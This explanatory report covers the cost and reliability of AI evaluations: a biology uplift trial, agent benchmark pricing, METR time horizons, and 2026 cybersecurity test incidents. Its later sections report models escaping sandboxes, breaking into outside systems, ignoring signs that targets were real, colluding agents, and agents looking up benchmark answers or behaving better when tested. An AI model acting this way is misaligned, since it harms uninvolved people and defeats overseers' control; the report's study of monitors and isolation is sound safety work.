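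The formula for comparing death rates in drug trials also gives the number of novices needed in each group. Its constant rises from 7.85 to 8.57 here because Active Site wanted a 90% chance of detecting an effect and tested only for an improvement. Detecting a doubling in the success rate from 30% to 60% takes about 43 people per group, but detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% takes about 390, because each person provides less information when almost everyone fails. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 8.7%, close to the benefit that the statistical model estimated for the core tasks, would take about 2,700 per group.

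Based on pilot work, Active Site had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Detecting that difference required about 75 people per group. The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was better suited to finding a large effect than a small one. Luca Righetti, a co-author, writes for METR that the results provide a baseline, so a future trial that found AI raising the success rate by, say, 15 percentage points would be easier to interpret. Detecting a rise from 6% to 21% takes only about 85 people per group. Counting intermediate steps also helps, because their success rates are closer to 50%, but reaching a late step is a less direct measure of whether someone could make a virus.

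### What the trial cost

Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The participants spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. The trial needed a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, with trained safety officers watching throughout. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an ethics board and a biosafety committee had to approve the plan and every change to it. An advisory board also considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous.

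Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, and points out that benchmarks can be expensive too. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the o3 result, cost $0.4 million to build, and that another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million. The comparison is fair only for a benchmark's first use, since a developer can then run it on a new model for little more than the price of computing. Righetti replies that most benchmarks stop being useful within months as models improve, so their cost per year of useful life is closer to that of a trial.

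He also argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use an extra model adds little to the total. Offering several models works if the question is how much the best available AI helps. But Active Site's participants switched freely between models, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. Comparing models would take a separate group for each.

### Results that arrive after the next model

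The laboratory sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, but Hong and colleagues did not publish the results until 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the sessions began. Righetti counts four frontier models launched during the trial. Participants gained access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through. By the time the results were published, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

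AI companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't run a trial like this on every model. Righetti proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper tests that companies run in between. If a trial finds more danger than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, but only if it still controls the model. Once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can keep running the original.

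Companies can also add safeguards before trial results are available. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it turned on stronger protections because it could no longer rule out, based on its tests, that the model would help people with a basic science background make weapons. The trial later suggested that models of that generation gave novices little help with lab work. Waiting for that result would have delayed the release by many months. Adding safeguards early also has a drawback, since they sometimes block legitimate questions from scientists.

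The delay matters more because newer models don't have the same weaknesses. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found this when they examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One part of the DNA task is done entirely on a computer, where participants choose which of the supplied pieces to use. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. But many of them had also requested extra pieces, and their notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 completed the task.

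That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 16% for the whole AI group. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain some of the failure that people had attributed to poor manual skill. The 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone else, because people who got the computer work right may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. The trial's null result is therefore poor evidence about current models.

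The trial's records remain useful, however, because researchers can test a new model on the same questions without recruiting anyone. The trial also helps researchers interpret cheaper studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The estimated benefit in the laboratory trial was 1.42 times. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, so the ratio between these figures can't be used to convert one kind of result into the other, but anyone who had used the computer result to forecast the laboratory result would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

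One trial can calibrate cheap tests only for models like those it included. It can't show whether the gap between results on a computer and in the laboratory narrows as models improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues give a good reason to expect that it does. The case for repeating the trial is therefore stronger than the case for relying on the first one. After seeing the results, the forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Those numbers may be too low, given how quickly models have corrected their mistakes.

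Later uplift trials have mostly tested written plans rather than laboratory work. Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better protocols with Claude Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, although assessors judged none of the protocols fully workable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection published in November, covers a small trial in which a novice used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans. Reflection says that its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2, which included a simulated laboratory where the model worked on harmless organisms. Automated tests like this are much faster than a trial,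 but they don't include novices.

### Stand-ins for dangerous work

No responsible researcher would ask novices to make a virus that could start a pandemic. A single success could do more harm than the trial was meant to prevent, and the trial's records could serve as instructions. Scale AI, which helped run the study of computer tasks, kept it entirely digital to limit this risk. Active Site chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that no participant carried out the whole sequence.

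Stand-in tasks are more useful for ruling out danger than for confirming it. The virus in the trial is easier to make than influenza, and Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. If novices fail at this easier task, they would probably fail at the real one under similar conditions, but success at the easier task would not show that they could make a weapon.

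But attackers may not face similar conditions. They could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home (which the trial's rules forbade), or get help from someone with experience. Some novices are also much more capable than others, and five people completed all three core tasks without any AI. The average effect may therefore matter less than the effect on the most capable few, but a group of 77 contains too few of them to measure that. Righetti considers trials with teams of experts essential, but they would be harder to staff, score and supervise.

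The forecasters also had to judge what success at the stand-in tasks would mean for real-world risk. In the follow-up survey, they put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%, assuming that AI still gave novices no large advantage. Their median estimate rose to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in the success rate to roughly double the risk. That estimate rests on their judgement, and no laboratory trial could safely check it.

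## Agent benchmarks: the price of measuring longer and more realistic work

Trials like Active Site's are too slow to repeat for every new model, so developers rely mostly on benchmarks. These were fairly cheap when models only had to answer questions, but some benchmarks that require agents to carry out tasks now cost more than many university groups can afford.

### Why agents cost more to test

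A tester marks a multiple-choice question by sending the model one prompt and comparing the reply with the answer key. An agent that has to fix a software bug reads the code, tries a change, runs the program, reads the error and tries again. The tester pays for all of this by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. At each step the agent usually rereads what it has done so far, so the bill grows faster than the number of steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 55,000 tokens in a ten-step task and about 5 million in a hundred-step one. Providers often charge less for text the model has just read, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

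Each agent run also needs its own computing environment with a browser, files or a code repository. The tester has to reset it afterwards so that one run can't affect the next.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000, or about $1.84 per run, on 21,730 runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service. A single benchmark could take weeks to run one task at a time, but they cut this to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once.

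The average hides enormous variation. In September 2025, Anthropic charged $15 for every million tokens that Claude Opus 4.1 read, while Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Costs also depend on the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected the price of testing one agent once on various benchmarks, as of April 2026:

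| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service requests | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software bugs | $4–$1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 |
| GAIA | 165 research questions | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | about $9,500 |

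More expensive agents aren't reliably better. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. Kapoor and colleagues also found that setting models to reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most runs.

Evaluators also have to check how agents got their scores. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help search the logs of four benchmarks and found that some agents had looked up the answers online. Others made mistakes that would be serious in real use, such as paying for a flight with the wrong credit card. The team also found that one scaffold for TAU-bench contained leaked test data, so they had to discard results they had already paid for. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of the airline benchmark.

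### PaperBench and the cost of marking

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is one of the more expensive agent benchmarks because both the work and the marking take so long. An agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch without looking at the original code (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025). Replicating each one would take a human expert at least several days.

Running OpenAI's o1 for 12 hours on one paper cost about $400 in model use, and having another model mark the result cost $66:

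20 × ($400 + $66) = $9,320

Hugging Face puts the total at about $9,500. Renting a graphics processor for the 240 hours would add $360 at the rate its article uses, so either figure is a fair estimate for one pass. But Starace and colleagues ran each model three times on every paper in their main experiment, which would cost about $28,000 per model at the same price per run.

These figures exclude the work of building the benchmark. Each paper has a marking scheme that breaks the replication into small pass-or-fail items, with 8,316 items across the 20 papers. Each scheme took several weeks to write, with help from an original author. A human expert needed tens of hours to mark one attempt, so OpenAI used a model instead. On attempts that people had also marked, the $66 judge scored 0.83 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. A judge costing $830 per paper scored 0.84.

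To find out how well people do, the team also recruited eight machine-learning researchers who had or were pursuing doctorates. They worked part-time on four of the papers for up to four weeks. On three of those papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

OpenAI offers a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which marks the agent's code without running it. This roughly halves the cost of the runs and cuts the cost of marking to $10 per paper. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the cheaper test is a poor substitute for the full one. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) cut costs further by using a smaller subset of Code-Dev and stopping each run after an hour, citing OpenAI's finding that its agents improved little after that. The time limit was sensible for those agents, but an agent that keeps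 making progress for ten hours would get little credit for it.

### Why question-and-answer benchmarks were easier to shorten

A large set of mostly question-and-answer tests can cost more in total than an agent benchmark. Stanford University's HELM, released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models, more than twice as much as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Researchers later found that most of this spending was unnecessary.

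A question that every model gets right doesn't affect their ranking. Many other questions separate the same strong models from the same weak ones, so a few of them can replace hundreds. Hugging Face describes a 2023 analysis by Perlitz and colleagues that cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. Their method uses little computing to test every model at first, then uses more on the leading ones, whose order is harder to settle.

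Another project, tinyBenchmarks, cut a test of 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full score to within about two percentage points. For a model that gets 70% right, an estimate from 100 randomly picked questions would typically be off by about four points. tinyBenchmarks uses item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

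Removing tasks works much less well for agent benchmarks. Hugging Face reports that a method by Ndzomga, which keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved, makes them 2 to 3.5 times cheaper with little change in the ranking. One reason the saving is small is that agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to remove. Such a cut leaves only 15 to 25 tasks in a benchmark of 50, whereas a benchmark with 14,000 questions can lose a much larger share and still have many left. Agents' results also vary more from one run to the next, and the ranking can change with the scaffold.

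Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much each of these matters. For a single benchmark with n tasks and k scaffolds, they measure how well a test ranks models as

reliability = V / (V + T/n + S/k + R/(nk))

V is how much the models really differ. T is how much their relative performance changes from task to task, S is how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and R is the remaining random variation. A reliability of 1 means that any similar test would rank the models the same way. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and R/(nk) but not S/k. If S equals V and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks.

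In the leaderboard data, which cover two or three scaffolds per benchmark, adding even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1. This hardly matters to a customer choosing between finished products, because each product comes with its own scaffold, and the benchmarks rank these complete systems with a reliability of at least 0.935. For the underlying models, reliability ranges from 0.841 down to 0.148, so some leaderboards are very weak evidence of which model is better.

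Hardy and colleagues also found a more promising way to save money when the goal is to rank models across many kinds of work. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, rather than taking them all from one, raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. They project that choosing tasks and scaffolds this way could cut costs by up to 83%, or almost sixfold, compared with the earlier factor of 3.5. The projection applies only to this goal and assumes that the other benchmarks already exist.

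### A good ranking does not show a low failure rate

All these savings preserve the agents' ranking. A hospital or bank also needs to know how often its chosen agent will fail, which it can't learn from a ranking because the best of ten agents may still fail on half its tasks.

Running each task only once also hides inconsistency. On one version of TAU-bench, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts at a task. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded all eight times on only 1.7% of tasks. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and very unreliable on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of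 these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Hugging Face calculates that doing every run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. By April 2026 the leaderboard's team had stopped adding models while it worked on reliability.

Paying for eight runs per task is a good way to measure how consistent an agent is, but it does little to make the agent's average score more precise. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, an agent's results follow METR's pattern, and it succeeds half the time on the mixed third. One run per task gives the agent's average score with a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Eight runs per task only reduce this to 6.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 50 tasks are in the benchmark. Running 400 different tasks once each takes the same number of runs and reduces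 the error to 2.5 points.

Proving that failures are rare takes more runs still. The rule of three gives the number of runs without a failure, and the last two columns show what they would cost at the average leaderboard price and at PaperBench's price:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | At $1.84 per run | At $466 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | $55 | $14,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | $140,000 |
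| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | $1.4 million |

For short tasks, the computing is affordable even in the last row. Writing the tasks is the bigger problem, because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent and can't fully replace new ones. If writing a marking scheme like PaperBench's takes even two weeks, one person would need nearly 12 years to write 300.

Some methods for shortening benchmarks also remove tasks that matter for safety testing. Ndzomga's filter drops tasks that agents solve more than 70% of the time, because they don't help much in identifying the best agent. But those are the tasks people are most likely to give an agent without checking the result, so a rare failure there can do the most damage.

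### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, because a benchmark score of 60% doesn't show how hard the tasks were. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them.

To get the human times, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, usually under the same instructions as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs. METR fits a curve to the results that has the form

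p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. With restarts, repairs to broken tasks and checks for cheating, the whole process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

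An agent with a long time horizon can still fail often on much shorter tasks. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, discusses a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of making a mistake that fails the task for every minute the task would take a human. Under this model, the longest tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are 1/69 as long as its time horizon, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. This is a rough guide, since METR's own curve fits its data somewhat better. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

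Human timings get more expensive as the tasks get longer. Suppose three experts attempt each task at $100 an hour:

8-hour task: 3 × 8 × $100 = $2,400

160-hour task: 3 × 160 × $100 = $48,000

Thirty of the longer tasks would cost $1.4 million, and each would occupy its experts for four working weeks. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every expert succeeds. Rein says that long tasks need people with more specialised skills, who charge more and still fail more often. If half of the experts failed, each at the very end of the task, it would take six attempts to record three successful completion times, and the cost of the 160-hour task would double to $96,000.

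METR (2026) calculated that horizons have doubled every 196 days for models since 2019. At that rate, going from 8 hours to 160 would take about two years and four months, though horizons have grown faster recently.

METR can save money by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take a human, but this makes the results less certain. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks and more often had to guess how long those would take a human. The model also failed too few of the tasks to show where its limit was.

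The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two experts could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change how fast they improve. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

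Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

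### What METR is measuring in late 2026

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February 2026, describes even METR's enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored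 philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can mark.

Open-ended tasks show something the old ones didn't, but METR has to pay for human judgement again, this time to mark the work. Agents that could design good tests would remove one of the largest expenses of testing, but the result on test design means METR can't hand that work over to them for now.

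METR also runs uplift trials to measure how much AI speeds up people's work. Its earlier design became unreliable because some software developers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour result, which is 1.8 times as fast.

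This design needs no human timings because the older model is the baseline, but it still takes many working hours. At $100 an hour, each participant's eight hours would cost $800, and the pilot covered only one task.

Models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use and behave better when tested, so testers have to make tests more realistic, which costs more.

### Who can still afford to check

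A company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model can easily afford a $9,500 test, but a university group would need about $170,000 to compare six agents on PaperBench with three runs each. Hugging Face argues that such costs leave the most demanding tests to the companies whose models are being tested. That is a real danger for benchmarks like PaperBench, but a small research grant can still cover the cheaper ones in the table, and the price of running a model of any given ability keeps falling.

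Usage limits and evaluators' limited capacity also restrict testing. OpenAI wanted to include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in PaperBench but couldn't finish the runs because Anthropic limits how much each customer can use its models. METR, one of the best-known independent evaluators, says its capacity is limited and it may skip some releases. In mid-2026, it had no time horizon for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

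Independent testing would cost less if evaluators reused each other's results instead of paying for the same runs again. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each test the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a single score that nobody else can build on. Hugging Face recommends sharing the result of every task in a common format, along with the scaffold and prompts, and supports Every Eval Ever, a project that collects these records. In its article, Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined. That seems exaggerated, since using a result twice halves its cost per use, and Ndzomga's filter already cuts costs by at least half.

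A better reason to share data is that other people can use it to ask new questions. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, and Hardy and colleagues used 29,923 runs from the leaderboard to test how reliable its rankings were. Repeating those runs would have cost about $55,000, at $1.84 each. METR publishes its raw data, so ErnestScribbler could test METR's trend without timing any experts.

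Sharing tasks and logs also has risks. Public tasks and solutions can end up in the training data of later models, or an agent can look them up. METR keeps some of its tasks private for this kind of reason. When studies rely on the same logs, an error like the leaked data in TAU-bench affects all of them. Some independent repetition is therefore worth paying for, especially when a result will influence whether a company releases a model.

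Outsiders who want to study a company's internal models and data need its permission, however much money they have. Anthropic gave METR this access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to remove confidential information before publication. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where Anthropic had removed something. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster, so readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

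## Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems in 2026

An agent benchmark usually affects only the people who run it, but between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or organisations. Evaluators suspended many of their tests. The rules they have since adopted make new tests slower to prepare and, in some ways, less realistic.

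### Why evaluators remove safeguards

The tests measure how well a model can hack. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Companies usually release their models with classifiers, which are filters that block attempts at cyberattacks. Evaluators switch the classifiers off because the tests would otherwise mostly measure the filters, and a low score would not show what the model could do for someone who got around them.

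Some evaluators also allowed internet access. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so an agent that can't may score lower in the test than it would if an attacker were using it. AISI's *Incident Report* gives this as AISI's reason for allowing access and describes both practices as common in testing advanced models.

Each of these choices removes a layer of protection. With the classifiers off, evaluators depend on the sandbox to contain the agent. If they also open the sandbox to the internet, they depend on the agent to restrain itself. AISI admits that it judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. The tests also make accidents more likely by rewarding agents for persisting and finding ways around obstacles. Evaluators run the tests many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to occur.

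### An escape, a mistake and a deliberate choice

OpenAI's test was the only one of the three in which models broke out of their environment, which OpenAI (2026) had designed to be highly isolated. The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and also used four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team noticed the activity separately. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

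OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other and the connection was open. The most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of a company's data. Another affected 15 systems unrelated to the test. When Anthropic published, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

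In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. In July, it had described the incidents as mainly operational failures, in which models that had been told everything was simulated mistook real systems for part of the exercise. After a closer study, it revised that explanation, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

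OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also reached a real website during a test run by Irregular, again because of a misconfigured connection.

AISI, by contrast, gave the models internet access deliberately. It ran a challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to selected partners, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One of the people targeted was a software maintainer unconnected to the test, who refused the agent's request. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that several cases came close, and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being careful.

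| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but models got out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Affected | Hugging Face and four accounts elsewhere | Outside organisations in four incidents | Software developers and online services |
| Noticed by | Security teams at both companies | Anthropic, in old transcripts | AISI's security monitoring |
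| Time until noticed | Days | Up to about seven months | About three days |

The last row shows how long agents could continue before anyone was able to stop them. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August.

### Why the rates are not comparable

Anthropic's and AISI's counts measure different things, so they can't be compared as failure rates. Anthropic's count is six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and AISI's is 10 out of 122, or about one in 12. The gap between them doesn't show that AISI's tests were almost 2,000 times as dangerous.

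All of AISI's runs had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were ones where it thought Claude could have obtained access, and the connection may have been open in only a small fraction of them. If it was open in 1,000, for example, the rate among those would be one in 167. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Dividing the seven runs by that number gives one in 69 million, but this rate is so low mainly because Anthropic searched so widely.

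The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into a real system, while AISI counted any action beyond the scope of the test, including failed attempts. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed that any outside system was compromised in the AISI case, so AISI's count might be zero by Anthropic's standard.

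Anthropic's prompts wrongly said there was no internet access, while AISI provided access without explaining how the agents could use it. Some of AISI's tasks also contained errors that made them look impossible to solve within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried a forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such instructions.

OpenAI's incident doesn't give a meaningful rate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those 700 agents were working together, so they are closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones.

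Comparing models within AISI's test makes more sense, since they faced the same challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the two models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, the chance of Mythos 5 doing at least this much worse would be under 2%. But the runs were not fully independent, because some agents used things that earlier agents had left online. The difference is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 behaved worse in this test, though somewhat weaker than the 2% suggests.

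### What the incidents cost

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the pause in internal tests as brief, and external tests had also resumed by the end of August. Irregular also suspended the evaluations involved. AISI took longer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most evaluation work around the start of October, after several of its teams had spent two months making improvements with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A pause of that length can leave a new model without an independent test before its release.

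Both companies also paused some training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, carries some of the same risks as testing because it also lets agents act in computing environments for long periods. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI also introduced strict controls on its infrastructure, which it said came "at the cost of research velocity".

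Nolan's article includes the move of about 150 product engineers to security and related work among Anthropic's new controls. That move and a freeze of about a month on changes to Anthropic's training environments both began in April, more than three months before Anthropic discovered the incidents. Neither should be counted in the cost of the incidents, although both suggest that Anthropic already considered its defences inadequate.

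Anthropic had 481 million transcripts to review, so it first ran a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to read. If reading each one costs ten cents, this second stage would cost $920,000, compared with $48 million for having Claude read them all. The actual cost could be higher, since the runs in the four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic found no other cases as serious as these four, which is strong evidence that there were none but not proof, because its first search had missed one.

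The new monitoring will be a continuing expense. Anthropic built a classifier that monitors agents as they work. If an action looks like an attempt to leave the test environment, the classifier blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Nolan reports that OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the model if staff can't resolve the alert in that time.

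Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the earlier incidents, and the live monitors reliably did. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Evaluators therefore need a monitor that can check what an agent's actions affect without relying on the agent's explanation.

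### Isolation by default

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and evaluators must verify this before each evaluation. Before the real test, they should also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. They should check that the task has a solution, because an agent that can't succeed within the task's rules is more likely to look for a way around them. During the test, a monitor must be able to stop the run.

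Evaluators must also tell the model in the prompt what it may and may not do. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas the false claim that there is no access gives the model a reason to think that whatever it finds is part of the exercise. Changing the wording adds almost nothing to the cost of a test, but evaluators can't rely on it alone, because an agent may ignore an instruction.

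Isolation can lower an agent's score by making the test less realistic. The agent may need documentation or software that the evaluators didn't think to provide. It also can't interact with people outside the sandbox, whose carelessness often matters in real attacks. Underestimating the agent is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a company may use the result to decide how strong its safeguards need to be. Evaluators can copy common tools and web pages into the sandbox, but someone has to choose and maintain them, and the agent may still need something else.

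AISI is trying to keep some of this realism by allowing only specific connections. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic will also consider exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its task. These compromises seem reasonable, but evaluators have to secure and monitor each additional connection.

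A sealed test also can't reveal how an agent would behave towards real outsiders, because the agent never meets any. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules, but it has since added one.

Evaluators have to test the isolation itself, because the most serious of the three events began in an environment that OpenAI meant to be isolated. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a stronger approach, with offline environments and several layers of defence that OpenAI tested using its own best models. By then the company had resumed training its most advanced models.

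### Replaying an incident in simulation

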